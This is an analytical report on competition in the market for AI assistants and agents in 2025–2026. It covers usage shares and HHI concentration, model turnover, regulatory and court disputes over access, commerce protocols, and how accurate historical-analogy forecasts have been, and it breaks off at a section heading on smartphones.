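Suppose everyone uses both assistant A and assistant B, 70 percent prefer A, and each person sends 80 percent of their requests to their favourite. A and B have the same number of users, but A receives 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 20 = 62 percent of requests. Cloud customers with two providers divide their spending in a similar way. A second assistant costs little to keep, and many people may use it only to check an answer or when their favourite is unavailable.

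Zou's participants named their main assistant for each of six kinds of task. Four in five had tried a second assistant, but only about 43 percent relied on different assistants for different tasks. This limits how much multi-homing protects businesses from a powerful assistant. A shop that ChatGPT excluded could in principle reach many of the same people through Gemini, but only when they used Gemini to shop.

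Coding was the main exception to ChatGPT's dominance. ChatGPT was the main assistant for 39 percent of coding users, Claude for 33 percent and Gemini for 15 percent, which gives an HHI between about 2,840 and 3,000. A general assistant can therefore lead overall while a specialist nearly matches it on one task. If specialists also emerge in shopping and travel, current overall shares will be a poor guide to shares in those areas.

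People also rate an assistant differently once they use it. Claude was among the three most trusted assistants for 76 percent of its users, compared with 41 percent of people who knew of it but didn't use it. Part of that gap may exist because people who already trust Claude are more likely to choose it, so the gap is weaker evidence than the experiment that paid Google users to try Bing.

When Zou weighted the sample to resemble all American adults, ChatGPT's share of main assistants fell to 52 percent and Gemini's rose to about 31 percent. Zou argues that this is the wrong comparison, because many adults don't use AI. Still, the shift suggests that ChatGPT's lead could narrow if late adopters resemble the groups given more weight here.

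The next table puts the measures side by side.

| What is counted | Source and period | ChatGPT (percent) | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistants used in the past month, US AI users | Zou, June 2026 | 29 | 1,960 |
| Monthly users, worldwide | Sensor Tower, via Tech Digest, May 2026 | 46.4 | 3,030–3,100 |
| Main assistant, US AI users | Zou, June 2026 | 58.2 | 4,100 |
| Sessions on six chatbots | Graphite, via EconoTimes, September 2026 | 81 | 6,630–6,740 |
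| Visits sent to websites | Loupia, August 2026 | 95 | 9,030 |

### The trend since 2023

ChatGPT's share of users fell from 65.3 percent in December 2024 to 52.8 percent in December 2025 and 46.4 percent in May 2026, according to Sensor Tower estimates listed by Digital Applied. At 65.3 percent, ChatGPT alone contributed 4,264 points to the HHI, so the index fell by at least 1,160 points over those 17 months. ChatGPT kept gaining users throughout, but its rivals gained them faster.

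Gemini was ChatGPT's main challenger. In December 2025, visits to Gemini's website rose by 28 percent while visits to ChatGPT's fell by almost 6 percent, according to Similarweb data in Fortune (2026). In February, Google announced that Gemini had 750 million monthly users, compared with an estimated 810 million for ChatGPT in late 2025. Three months later, Sensor Tower estimated that Gemini had only 662 million, so the size of ChatGPT's lead depends on the source.

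The trend in sessions is less clear. Graphite found that ChatGPT's sessions were roughly flat from July 2025 to June 2026, then started to rise again. Monthly sessions across the six chatbots grew by 37 percent, or about 20.5 billion, in the year to September 2026. The five rivals together had fewer than 15 billion sessions that September, so ChatGPT's monthly sessions must have grown by at least 5.8 billion. Its falling share of users up to May is therefore weak evidence that people are abandoning it.

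For 2023, the available series covers models rather than assistants. Du (2026) reports in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that the HHI for model services fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, while OpenAI's share fell from 65 to 34 percent. DeepSeek's share rose from zero to 13 percent within 18 months. The datasets Du describes cover prices, training costs and model characteristics but not sales, so the market shares used to calculate the HHI are hard to check.

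Du calls the latest figure "moderately concentrated" because it is below 2,500, the 2010 US threshold for a highly concentrated market. Under the current threshold of 1,800, the model market was highly concentrated on all five dates that Du gives. Concentration still fell substantially, from the equivalent of 2.2 equal-sized firms to 4.8.

### New leading models, stable concentration

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) provides more detailed evidence on models. It uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests from app developers to hundreds of models, and from Microsoft Azure, which sells a narrower selection to businesses. It measures use in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

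Anthropic, Google and xAI each led OpenRouter at some point in 2025. The ten most-used models in December 2025 had about 60 percent of all use, up from about 30 percent in September, and none of them had been on the market in February. But overall concentration hardly changed. The leading company usually had 25 to 50 percent of use and the second 15 to 30 percent. Many of the PC software markets that Tellis and colleagues studied also stayed concentrated while their leaders changed. A journal version by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, also titled *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, likewise found frequent turnover on OpenRouter.

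Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, measured how OpenRouter revenue shifted between models from February 2024 to October 2026. A leading model's share typically halved within twelve weeks and fell by 96 percent within a year. Newer models from other companies took about four-fifths of the lost share.

This seems to conflict with MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us*, which reports that Fradkin found new models rarely draw demand from other companies' users. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, for example, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell almost as much as use of the new model rose. Use of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash barely changed.

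Market growth can explain how both findings hold. OpenRouter's revenue grew about twelvefold during a typical leading model's first year. Among leading models still on sale after a year, the median earned only 8 percent less than before, even though its share had fallen sharply. Much of the new business went to newer models, often from other companies. AWS similarly lost cloud market share while its revenue kept growing. Demirer and colleagues looked at the 20 days around each release, which is too short a period to show that shift.

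Turnover also varies by task. A leading model's share of tokens halves in about nine weeks in programming and seven months in role-play, while Zhang and colleagues found no decline in translation. A leading agent could be much less secure if buying and booking turn out to be more like programming than translation.

Most businesses rely mainly on one model. Among Azure's customers, the share that used more than one model in a month rose from about 25 percent in mid-2023 to 50 percent in mid-2025. But most of those customers put over 90 percent of their use on a single model, which Demirer and colleagues take as a sign that businesses were experimenting. The data are seriously limited because OpenAI's were the only widely used models on Azure at the time. A customer that used two OpenAI models counted as multi-homing, while one that used an OpenAI model on Azure and Claude through another cloud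 provider did not.

*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) reports that 70 percent of OpenRouter users buy from at least two providers and that the average account uses more than five models. Developers there can change models by editing one line of text, so the marketplace attracts people who want to switch. Their rate of switching is probably an upper limit for businesses with long contracts. OpenRouter also handles only about 2 percent of the world's tokens.

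### Tokens, dollars and business spending

A model can have a much larger share of spending than of use. In February 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 47 percent of OpenRouter's tokens but 83 percent of its paid revenue, according to Zhang and colleagues. The model cost more than many rivals, and the token count included free use. That model contributed about 2,200 points to an HHI based on tokens and about 6,900 to one based on revenue.

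Over the whole period, the ten highest-earning models received 88 percent of paid revenue in a typical week. Revenue shares differ from token shares partly because of cheap open-source models, which anyone can download and run. Demirer and colleagues found that these models cost about 90 percent less than closed models of similar ability, yet they never accounted for a majority of use. Revenue is the better measure for forecasting who profits from AI. Tokens may be more useful for forecasting whose models people depend on, although a long document uses more tokens than a short purchase order, regardless of which matters more.

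Demirer and colleagues calculated HHIs of 3,000 to 5,000 for many categories of use, including programming, health and marketing, and almost 8,000 for translation, all well above the HHI for OpenRouter as a whole. Suppose two companies shared two equally large uses, with one holding 90 percent of programming and the other 90 percent of translation. Each use would have an HHI of 8,200, but the combined market would have an HHI of 5,000.

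There is less evidence on business spending outside OpenRouter, and it is older. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, surveyed 150 technical leaders in mid-2025 and found that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI among business customers, as Awan and colleagues report. The firm also estimated that businesses' annual spending on direct access to models had grown from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion in the first half of that year, according to Demirer and colleagues. Because spending was growing so fast, shares from mid-2025 may be of little use for predicting shares at the end of 2026.

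The consumer and business markets also had different leaders. ChatGPT was far ahead among consumers in 2026, while OpenAI had already lost its lead among business customers in Menlo's survey a year earlier. This fits the expectation, based on cloud computing, that the two markets may end up with different structures.

### Conversation and delegated action

Most of these figures don't distinguish people who ask an assistant for advice from people who have it do a task. OpenRouter's data come closest to making this distinction. Borri and colleagues found that requests in which a model used an external tool accounted for almost no tokens in 2024 and about half by April 2026. These requests' share of spending rose more slowly because the price per token fell.

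A tool call can be a web search or a test of some code, so half of AI use is not necessarily shopping or booking. Zhang and colleagues found that coding agents were among the marketplace's largest applications by 2026. Agents also reread the same instructions and files at each step, so one task can use far more tokens than a conversation.

Consumer data provide even less evidence about delegation. Zou's six kinds of task were information, coding, work or study, creative work, personal advice and companionship, with no category for buying or booking. According to Southern, the use of AI for search could no longer be reliably compared with the use of search engines in the report with the 76 billion sessions. If analysts cannot separate searching from other uses, they will have even more trouble finding the few sessions in which an assistant spends money.

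These data capture almost no use of personal agents launched since mid-2026, such as OpenAI's dots. Sensor Tower's shares and Zou's survey date from May and June, and Borri and colleagues' records end in April. Graphite's September count could include some use of personal agents, but because people can use a dot without opening ChatGPT, ten purchases made through a dot might count as one session or none.

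The dollar value of completed purchases and bookings would be a better measure. Each assistant maker can count only its own. Card networks already issue the tokens for ChatGPT Wallet purchases, and if rival assistants pay in the same way, the networks could calculate each one's share of spending.

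## Who controls access to users and services

Apple and Google came to dominate app distribution because they decided what came with the phone and what other companies' software could do on it. An AI assistant needs access to users, through a phone, browser or messaging app, and to the shops and services where it carries out their tasks. Other companies control much of this access, and in 2025 and 2026 courts and regulators ruled on several attempts to keep rival assistants out.

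### The French inquiry

France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, examined these questions in *Avis n° 26-A-05* (2026). It opened the inquiry on its own initiative on January 8, 2026, and received written comments from about 40 companies and organisations between January 29 and March 6. It also held hearings and consulted competition agencies abroad, then adopted the opinion on July 17. Such an opinion does not decide whether anyone broke the law. Many points in this one rest on replies from unnamed companies, some of which compete with or depend on the firms they describe.

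In a small experiment, the authority also put 350 shopping questions and 200 follow-ups to ChatGPT and Gemini, covering electronics, household appliances, hotels and transport. When it asked Gemini for specific offers, the price-comparison site Idealo appeared among the sources for 87 percent of the answers. The authority does not claim that these results are statistically significant, but they suggest that an assistant can come between users and an older intermediary without replacing it.

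The finding that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic hold more than 84 percent of the market comes from Sensor Tower, so it does not independently confirm Sensor Tower's May figures for user shares. It also provides little evidence about delegated purchases, because no agent in France could yet complete one when the authority published its opinion.

### Easy to enter, hard to grow

The authority found that companies can start offering agents fairly easily. A company can build an agent on someone else's model, either by paying the developer for access or by running an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Even large companies do this. Amazon's shopping assistant has used Anthropic's Claude, and Apple uses models from OpenAI and Google.

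Much of this trade runs through marketplaces owned by the big cloud companies. In mid-2026, Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sold access to Claude Opus 4.8. Amazon and Microsoft sold GPT-5, while only Google sold Gemini 3. The French clouds Scaleway and OVH carried several open-weight models but none of the American companies' proprietary ones. A new agent maker can therefore choose among many models, but it will often buy them from a company with its own agent. The authority wants the European Commission to consider bringing these marketplaces under the Digital Markets Act.

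Renting a model also carries the risk that the supplier will raise its price or change the model, or that a government will intervene. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to two of its strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government lifted the order a few weeks later, but a European company whose agent relied on either model would have had to replace it immediately.

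Growth is much harder than entry, mainly because a new agent has to reach users. Google can preinstall Gemini on Android phones, Microsoft puts Copilot in Word and Excel, and Meta offers Meta AI inside WhatsApp, which has 3 billion users. Built-in agents also tend to get deeper access to the user's files, calendar and messages than outside agents can. Respondents told the authority that outside agents sometimes face limits on speed or functions that built-in agents do not.

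Running costs are another obstacle. The authority cites an estimate by the consultancy EY that an answer cost 4 cents in 2023, while a complex task handled by an agent costs an average of $1.20 in 2026. At that price, an agent's maker would spend $12 million a day if 10 million people each delegated one task a day. This favours rich companies, but it also makes agents expensive to offer for free.

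### Meta and WhatsApp

In October 2025, Meta introduced new terms for WhatsApp's business service that excluded rivals of Meta AI, with full effect from January 15, 2026. Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the terms in December, and the European Commission opened its own case that month. Meta then offered to readmit rival assistants for a fee.

The Commission rejected this offer and ordered Meta on June 9, 2026, to restore free access. The Straits Times (2026), in *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free*, reported that Meta had five working days to comply and that the Commission had last used an interim order like this in 2019. *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026) reported that the order lasts until June 2029 or the end of the investigation, which has no deadline. Meta said it would appeal, calling the order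 "regulatory overreach subsidized by the many European companies that pay".

Meta had also argued that rivals did not need WhatsApp, but the Commission disagreed in its full decision, published in October (MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*). ChatGPT's success gives Meta's argument some support, since OpenAI owns no messaging service. The argument is weaker for little-known assistants, which have more to gain from appearing in an app people already open every day.

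### Android

The Commission opened a separate case on January 27, 2026, about how well rival assistants can work on Android phones. It proposed measures in April and adopted two binding decisions on July 16. The first is meant to give competing AI services the same access to Android features that Gemini has, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026).

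The decision covers 11 functions, according to btw.media. Users will be able to summon a rival assistant by holding down the home button or saying a wake word, and the rival will be able to use the AI models stored on the phone and act inside other apps. The Commission's examples include ordering food and sending an email from the user's preferred app (*Commission seeks feedback on measures to ensure interoperability with Google's Android*, 2026). Google objects that such deep permissions bypass the phone's safeguards and could cause a security disaster (Siddiqui, 2026, *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features*).

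Most of these changes are due in Android 18 by August 1, 2027. The second decision requires Google to share anonymised search data with other search engines, including chatbots that search the web, starting in January 2027. Google can challenge both decisions in court (Law Society Gazette's *Google must act on EU DMA guidance* (2026)).

The search experiments suggest that equal access removes a handicap in quality but does not reach people who never reconsider their default. Choice screens for search engines reduced Google's share far more in Russia, where it had a strong local rival, than in the EU. The Android decision is closer to the Russian case in this respect, because ChatGPT is already better established than Gemini. The data-sharing decision may matter less if chatbots would gain as little from shared data as Allcott and colleagues estimated for Bing.

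### Apple and the American search remedies

Apple decides which assistants work inside Siri. At first it allowed only ChatGPT, an arrangement that xAI, the maker of Grok, challenged in a US court in 2025. Early in 2026, Apple and Google agreed that Gemini models would power a new version of Siri. Under the deal, Google supplies the model and Apple still controls access to the user, so a request to Siri would count toward Google's share of models and Apple's share of assistants.

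The new Siri app in iOS 27, the 2026 version of the iPhone's software, opens with Siri and lets the user switch to ChatGPT (Mendes, 2026, *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT*). Press reports had suggested that Apple would admit other assistants too, but it did not announce this at its June conference (Pritchard, 2026, *WWDC 2026 was Apple's AI renaissance*). In September a programmer found code in iOS 27 that would let Claude appear in Siri in the same way as ChatGPT (MacRumors, 2026, *Apple's Siri AI Can Be Swapped Out for Claude, ChatGPT, Code Shows*). The code is in private frameworks, which outside developers cannot use without Apple. Apple has therefore prepared to open Siri further, but it still decides when to do so and which assistants to admit.

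In the U.S. search case against Google, Judge Mehta extended the remedies to AI products. His opinion of September 2, 2025, barred Google from exclusive contracts for the Gemini app, as well as for search, Chrome and Google Assistant. He allowed Google to keep paying for placement and did not require it to sell Chrome. The final judgment limits default contracts to one year. Both sides' appeals are pending.

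Under these rules, a phone maker can accept payment from Google for distributing Gemini and still install a competitor. Samsung phone owners can already open Perplexity by saying "Hey Plex". Yearly contracts also let rivals bid regularly for the default, but the company that earns the most from each user can still make the highest offer.

### Amazon against Perplexity

Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an agent that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and buy things. On October 31, 2025, Amazon demanded that Perplexity stop. Amazon argued that agents must identify themselves so that it can protect customers' data and the quality of its service. Perplexity replied that Amazon was protecting its advertising revenue, which depends on people looking at the site.

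A federal court in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent on March 9, 2026, but the order was on hold during Perplexity's appeal. The Ninth Circuit appeals court threw it out on August 4. The judges thought Amazon was unlikely to prove that the agent had "accessed" its servers in breach of computer hacking laws (Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*). In the court's view, the user accesses the site through the agent (Rijo (2026), *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). The court added that a ban "would impair consumer choice" (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026)).

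Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but on September 10 the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)). The ruling concerned a preliminary injunction and binds only the federal courts in the western United States, so Rijo goes somewhat too far in concluding that no statute now lets retailers bar agents.

The ruling also does not oblige Amazon to serve agents. A shop can still use technical barriers to block them, and Amazon was still keeping agents from buying on its site when OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet in November. Shops lose little by refusing agents at present, since less than 5 percent of the traffic to French shopping sites comes from them. The French authority thinks that share could approach 25 percent by 2030, and shops would then lose much more by blocking agents.

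### Two protocols for shops

Sellers that want business from AI agents can use one of two main protocols, which are sets of rules that let an agent read a catalogue, fill a basket and pay. OpenAI and Stripe introduced the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) in September 2025. Google launched the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) in January 2026 with a coalition that includes Shopify, Walmart, Carrefour, Visa and Stripe.

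ACP and UCP admit merchants differently. To use ACP, a merchant applies to join the programme, sends its catalogue in regular data feeds, and builds the connections that take an order through to payment. To use UCP, a merchant lists its services and payment methods in a file at a standard address on its own website, where any agent that supports the protocol can read it. Agent makers therefore have more say at the outset over which merchants take part in ACP than in UCP.

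Both protocols are open source, so other companies can use and adapt the code, but this does not determine who approves changes to the official version. Most respondents to the French inquiry feared that a dominant company could take control of a standard and write its rules. In late 2025, Anthropic gave up sole control of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a more general standard for connecting agents to software, by moving it to a foundation within the Linux Foundation, a non-profit host of open-source projects. By then, developers were running more than 10,000 MCP servers, programs that make a service available to agents.

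Adoption of the commerce protocols is harder to judge. Shopify, which has millions of merchants, and the marketplace Etsy support both protocols, but this does not show how many of their shops take orders from agents. Several companies told the French authority that no standard was generally accepted by July 2026, although UCP was spreading quickly. Many shops are not ready for either protocol. Mirakl, which sells a tool to help shops get ready, estimates that an agent could reliably recommend a product from fewer than 1 percent of French web pages.

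The protocols should make it easy for sellers to multi-home, or sell through several assistants at once. If 1,000 shops each built a separate connection to each of five assistants, they would need 5,000 connections. With one shared protocol, each shop and each assistant builds one connection, for a total of 1,005. If every shop supports two protocols and every assistant supports one, the total is 2,005, which is still well under half of 5,000. A shop on Shopify may have to do almost nothing, because Shopify can build the connection once for all its shops.

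When it costs little for shops to connect to AI assistants, the market is less likely to tip toward one assistant. The competitive bottleneck remains, however, because a shop connected to five assistants may still depend on each one to reach different customers.

### Taking memories to another assistant

Users also choose how much to invest in one assistant. In March 2026, Anthropic promoted a tool that lets people transfer information about them from another assistant to Claude. The user pastes a request written by Anthropic into the old assistant, then copies the summary it produces into Claude. Google has offered a similar feature for Gemini in France since early May.

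The summary does not include the full record of past conversations or the project spaces that store files and working instructions. If the old agent had permission to use other services, such as email or a calendar, the user must grant that permission again to the new one. Corrections that taught the old agent how to do a job may carry over only if the summary includes them.

The method also depends on the old assistant's maker, which could instruct the assistant to refuse such requests. It suits people who switch permanently, since someone who uses two assistants would have to repeat the transfer whenever either one learned something new. For companies, the authority lists further obstacles, including staff training, security approvals and multi-year contracts.

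These import tools make switching assistants easier for people who mostly chat, but are much less help to people who delegate tasks. If assistants take over more errands, switching could become harder even as the tools improve.

### Growth without a device

OpenAI and Anthropic are the best evidence that distribution does not decide the market. Neither owns a phone operating system, an office suite or a large messaging service. OpenAI claimed more than 900 million weekly users and 50 million subscribers in March 2026. The French authority attributes OpenAI's position largely to being first, and notes that the company still distributes ChatGPT mainly by itself. Anthropic, by contrast, offers Claude through Slack, Microsoft 365, a Chrome extension and all three large clouds, as well as its own apps.

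Some companies with excellent distribution have done much worse. People tried Copilot because it was built into Office and Meta AI because it was built into WhatsApp, but in Zou's survey, few users of either assistant relied mainly on it.

Gemini's growth supports the opposite view. Google says Gemini grew from 400 million to more than 900 million monthly users in the year to May 2026, with Android, search and Google's office software all leading people to it. Gemini's models also improved, so distribution cannot explain all of this growth. Anthropic is also less independent than it looks, because Google, Microsoft and Amazon own several of the channels it uses and sell competing agents.

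ChatGPT also grew as a conversation service, which needs no more permission than any other website or ordinary app. An agent that reads the screen and works inside other apps needs much more access from the phone maker. OpenAI's dots avoid part of this problem because they run in the cloud. They can shop on websites that allow them, but a task that can only be done in a phone app may still require the phone maker's cooperation.

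A built-in assistant's share could therefore depend heavily on the mix of errands. In the earlier example, being the default raised its share from 30 to 54 percent. Suppose it gets 54 percent of errands that need deep access to the phone and 30 percent of the rest. If a quarter of errands need such access, its overall share is 36 percent. If three-quarters do, its share is 48 percent. Distribution has not decided the market for conversation, but it could matter more for delegated tasks.

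### Which features hold now

The table applies the structural features from economic theory to assistants as of late 2026. Defaults have their own row because of their importance in search and mobile.

| Feature | Does it hold for agents now? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Strong network effect | Probably not | One user gains nothing directly from another's use of ChatGPT; shops and developers could create an indirect effect |
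| Differing tastes | Partly | Claude nearly matches ChatGPT in coding, but ChatGPT leads in most other uses |
| Multi-homing by users | Yes, with limits | Most people try several assistants, but rely mainly on one |
| Multi-homing by sellers | Possible, not yet general | Open protocols make it cheap, but many catalogues are not ready for agents |
| Switching costs | Low for chat, higher for delegation | Import tools move a summary of the user, but not permissions or projects |
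| Fixed costs that rise with market size | Yes for models, less for agents | Agent makers can rent models, and their own costs mostly rise with use |
| Data feedback | Plausible but unmeasured | Companies told the French authority that use improves agents; none of the evidence shows by how much |
| Pooled bargaining power | No sign yet | Agents still bring shops little business |
| Translation between services | Partly | Agents can operate many websites, but some large sites block them |
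| Marketplaces that admit only their own agents | In part | Amazon keeps outside agents from buying, although it lost its injunction against Perplexity |
| Defaults and control of the device | Yes, but not decisive for chat | Apple and Google control deep access to phones; EU rules should loosen Google's hold from 2027 |

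## How accurate forecasts by historical analogy have been

Researchers have tested forecasting by analogy on conflicts, investments, films, consumer electronics and construction projects, but they did not test forecasts of market concentration. For platform markets, the record consists of individual forecasts by analysts, journalists and regulators. Some expected a leader to last when it was about to fall, and others expected a market to stay divided when two systems were about to take it over.

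### Predicting decisions in conflicts

In the main test of structured analogies, Green and Armstrong (2007, *Structured analogies for forecasting*) asked experts to predict the decisions people had made in eight conflict situations. Experts who relied on unaided judgment were right 32 percent of the time, little better than chance. Experts who used structured analogies matched the outcome of each similar past case to one of the possible decisions, and an administrator turned their answers into a forecast. These forecasts were right 46 percent of the time.

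Accuracy was 60 percent among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. That result is harder to interpret because experts were not randomly assigned experience or a second analogy. Those who can name several similar cases may know more, or may have had an easier conflict to predict. Working together did not improve the forecasts. In an earlier version, *Structured analogies in forecasting*, Green (2004) described the conflicts as difficult to forecast, so the method may add less where unaided experts already do well.

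Predicting a conflict means choosing from a short list of decisions, whereas predicting a market share means estimating a quantity that depends on millions of users, often years ahead. The test is more relevant to some of the decisions that will shape the market for assistants, such as whether Amazon will let outside agents buy on its site, because those also involve a few identifiable parties choosing among a few options.

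### Predicting sales of new electronics

Product sales are closer to the subject because the forecaster has to predict numbers over several years. Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran (2013), in *The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales of new electronics products*, used the Bass model, a standard description of how a product spreads:

new buyers in a year = (p + q × Y/m) × (m − Y)

Here m is the eventual number of buyers and Y is the number so far. The coefficient p represents people who buy on their own initiative, and q represents the influence of existing buyers. Suppose 20 million of an eventual 100 million buyers have bought a product, p is 0.02 and q is 0.4. The model then predicts (0.02 + 0.4 × 0.2) × 80 million, or 8 million new buyers in the next year.

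A product not yet on sale has no sales data from which to estimate p and q, so Goodwin and colleagues took the values from 23 older products, including televisions, fax machines and answering machines. They used these values to predict American sales of 21 newer products, including DVD players, digital cameras and smartphones. The table gives the average error as a percentage of a product's mean annual sales.

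| Where p and q came from | Average error (percent) |
|---|---|
| The new product's own sales, known only afterwards | 13.7 |
| The best single analogy, known only afterwards | 30.1 |
| All 23 analogies | 53.3 |
| The five most similar analogies | 53.4 |
| The three most similar analogies | 59.4 |
| The single most similar analogy | 64.9 |
| One analogy picked at random | 69.3 |

The researchers judged similarity on 13 characteristics, such as whether a product was portable and how many days an average earner had to work to buy it. Yet the most similar product did not predict significantly better than a random one. For DVD players, forecasting from the closest match gave an error of 113 percent, while averaging the five closest gave an error of 15.7 percent. Averaging helps because the peculiarities of individual products partly cancel out. Most of the improvement came from the first five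 or six analogies.

Averaging past cases cannot remove an error they all share. Existing buyers influenced new ones much more strongly among the newer products, perhaps because of the internet or because prices fell faster. Goodwin and colleagues estimated that q, which measures this influence, had risen by 0.485 for reasons unrelated to the amount of data, and nobody could have known this in 1995. Using search, mobile, app stores and cloud as precedents for AI agents carries a similar risk. If people switch assistants more readily than they switched search engines or phones, all four precedents could bias forecasts in the same direction.

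The real task is also harder than this test. Goodwin and colleagues took the eventual market size from later sales, but a company making a forecast would have to guess it. They also predicted sales of whole product categories, not each firm's share. Earlier studies had even less data. In one that they describe, managers judged that satellite television would spread like cable in the 1980s rather than colour television in the 1960s. The resulting forecast looked promising, but the test had only five observations.

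### Investments, films and railways

*Robust analogizing and the outside view* (Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer, 2012) also found that a broad reference class did better than a few familiar cases, in a study of private-equity investments. McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* describes an exercise of this kind, in which staff at a private-equity company traced an investment's path step by step and arrived at a median expected return of about 50 percent. They then found that this was more than double the return on the closest group of similar investments. Because the investment was still under way, the exercise could show that the forecast was unusual for its class but not whether it was wrong.

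Lovallo and colleagues tested similarity-based forecasting on films. This method gives more weight to the past cases that most resemble the new one. If three past films earned $20 million, $60 million and $100 million, and their similarity to a new film gives them weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the forecast is 4 + 18 + 50, or $72 million. The method produced better forecasts than regression models. Lovallo said in a McKinsey interview, *How to take the 'outside view'*, that each film was compared with 40 others, and that the similarity ratings were based on little more than a poster and a line or two of description. By contrast, the head of a major studio told McKinsey Quarterly that he typically used one comparison and never more than two.

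Similarity ratings helped with films but hardly at all with electronics. Studios release many films every year, so a forecaster can find 40 that are both recent and similar, whereas the 23 electronic products went on sale over more than four decades. Platform markets are more like electronics in that few past cases are both recent and similar.

The best-known practical use of reference classes is in construction. People tend to underestimate a job's time and cost even when they know that most similar jobs ran over, which Collins calls the planning fallacy in *The outside view*. Bent Flyvbjerg, a planning researcher, and two colleagues studied 258 transport projects and found that costs exceeded forecasts by 28 percent on average, and by 45 percent for rail. British government guidance based on such data told planners to add 40 percent to a rail budget for an even chance of staying within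 it, and 57 percent for a four-in-five chance.

strategy+business' *Looking Outside: A Fresh Approach to Project Management* recounts how an outside view of a rail project called the A-Train put off a major investor. That shows the method can change a decision, but not that its forecast was accurate.

Forecasting by historical analogy suits cost overruns unusually well because there are hundreds of past projects, the same quantity is measured for each, and planners usually err in the same direction. Forecasters of platform markets have few past cases, several competing measures of concentration, and no consistent bias to correct.

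Forecasters also disagree about what counts as similar. *Reference Class Forecasting Depends on How You Define "Similar"* raises this problem for construction, and it is much worse for new technology. *Model Combination and Adjustment* quotes a complaint by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about risks from AI, that everyone who takes the outside view seems to choose a different reference class and get a different answer. Critics call this "reference class tennis". The economist Robin Hanson replied that forecasters should prefer categories that a substantial intellectual community has already found useful. For AI assistants, that would favour established economic categories, such as two-sided platforms, over ones invented for the argument.

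### AOL and the telephone comparison, 2001

In January 2001 the FCC, the American communications regulator, approved a merger between the internet provider AOL and the media company Time Warner. AOL dominated text-based instant messaging, and the FCC feared it would also dominate newer forms, such as video messaging. According to Next TV's *AOL-Time Warner Deal Closes*, the FCC therefore required the company, as a condition of approval, to open any advanced messaging network to one competitor immediately and to two more within 180 days of launch.

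The reasoning relied partly on an analogy. According to IT World Canada, FCC chairman William Kennard compared AOL's database of users' names, which also recorded who was online, to a system of phone numbers that every messaging company needed. Michael Powell, then a commissioner, called the competitive analysis flawed. He also objected that the FCC was making rules for a product that did not yet exist, according to InternetNews' *FCC to Lift AOL Video IM Ban*.

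In April 2003 AOL asked the FCC to remove the condition, and the FCC did so that year. Powell, who was chairman by then, wrote in *Statement of Chairman Michael K. Powell* that events had confirmed his view. Dissenting commissioners pointed out that AOL's market share had slipped only slightly in more than two years. Over a longer period Powell's view looks right, since AOL never dominated video messaging and closed its messenger in 2017.

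The regulator's forecast was never properly tested, however. It expected AOL to dominate unless it was forced to open its network, and the condition was in force during the first years when AOL could have become dominant. The European Commission's 2026 decisions on Android will face the same problem. If Gemini fails to dominate Android phones after rivals gain equal access, that will not prove the Commission was wrong to worry.

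The telephone comparison also left out the cost of joining a second network. A household had to pay for a second telephone line to reach people on a rival network, but an AOL user could install Yahoo's or Microsoft's messenger alongside AOL's for free.

### MySpace, 2007

In *Will MySpace ever lose its monopoly?* (Guardian, February 8, 2007), Keegan thought MySpace, then the leading social network, was well on the way to becoming a "natural monopoly", as quoted in Afflictor's *MySpace Is Well On The Way To Becoming What Economists Call A 'Natural Monopoly'*. According to Boing Boing's *Facebook deathwatch* (2018), he considered and dismissed several possible challengers, and Facebook was not among them.

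TechNewsWorld's *MySpace Is a Natural Monopoly* again relied on the telephone as an example of a market that network effects would leave with one provider unless the government intervened.

Facebook's share of visitors to social networks had already risen from 10.59 to 16.03 percent in a year, according to Silicon Republic's *MySpace scrabbles to hold top position*, although MySpace members still visited more often and stayed longer. Facebook passed MySpace in American visitors in 2009. ChatGPT is now in a similar position, with heavy use but a falling share of users, so its 81 percent share of sessions is weaker evidence of a secure lead than it may seem.

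Keegan reasonably worried about monopoly, but he picked the wrong company. Social networking remained concentrated, and Meta was far ahead by 2022. A closer analogy was available in 2007, because Friendster had already lost its lead among social networks. *Social network site changes over time*, by Wilkinson and Thelwall, notes that Friendster, MySpace and Facebook were the most popular networks in turn.

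Structured analogies might have helped, depending on how the administrator combined them. Suppose an expert in 2007 had rated three cases for their similarity to MySpace, giving the telephone network 8 out of 10, Friendster 7 and AOL's messenger 4. The telephone monopoly had lasted for decades, while Friendster had fallen and AOL was slipping. A forecast based on the most similar case would have predicted that MySpace would keep its lead. Weighting all three cases by similarity would have given MySpace an 11 in 19 chance, or 58 percent, of losing it.

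### Smartphones, 2009 and 2011

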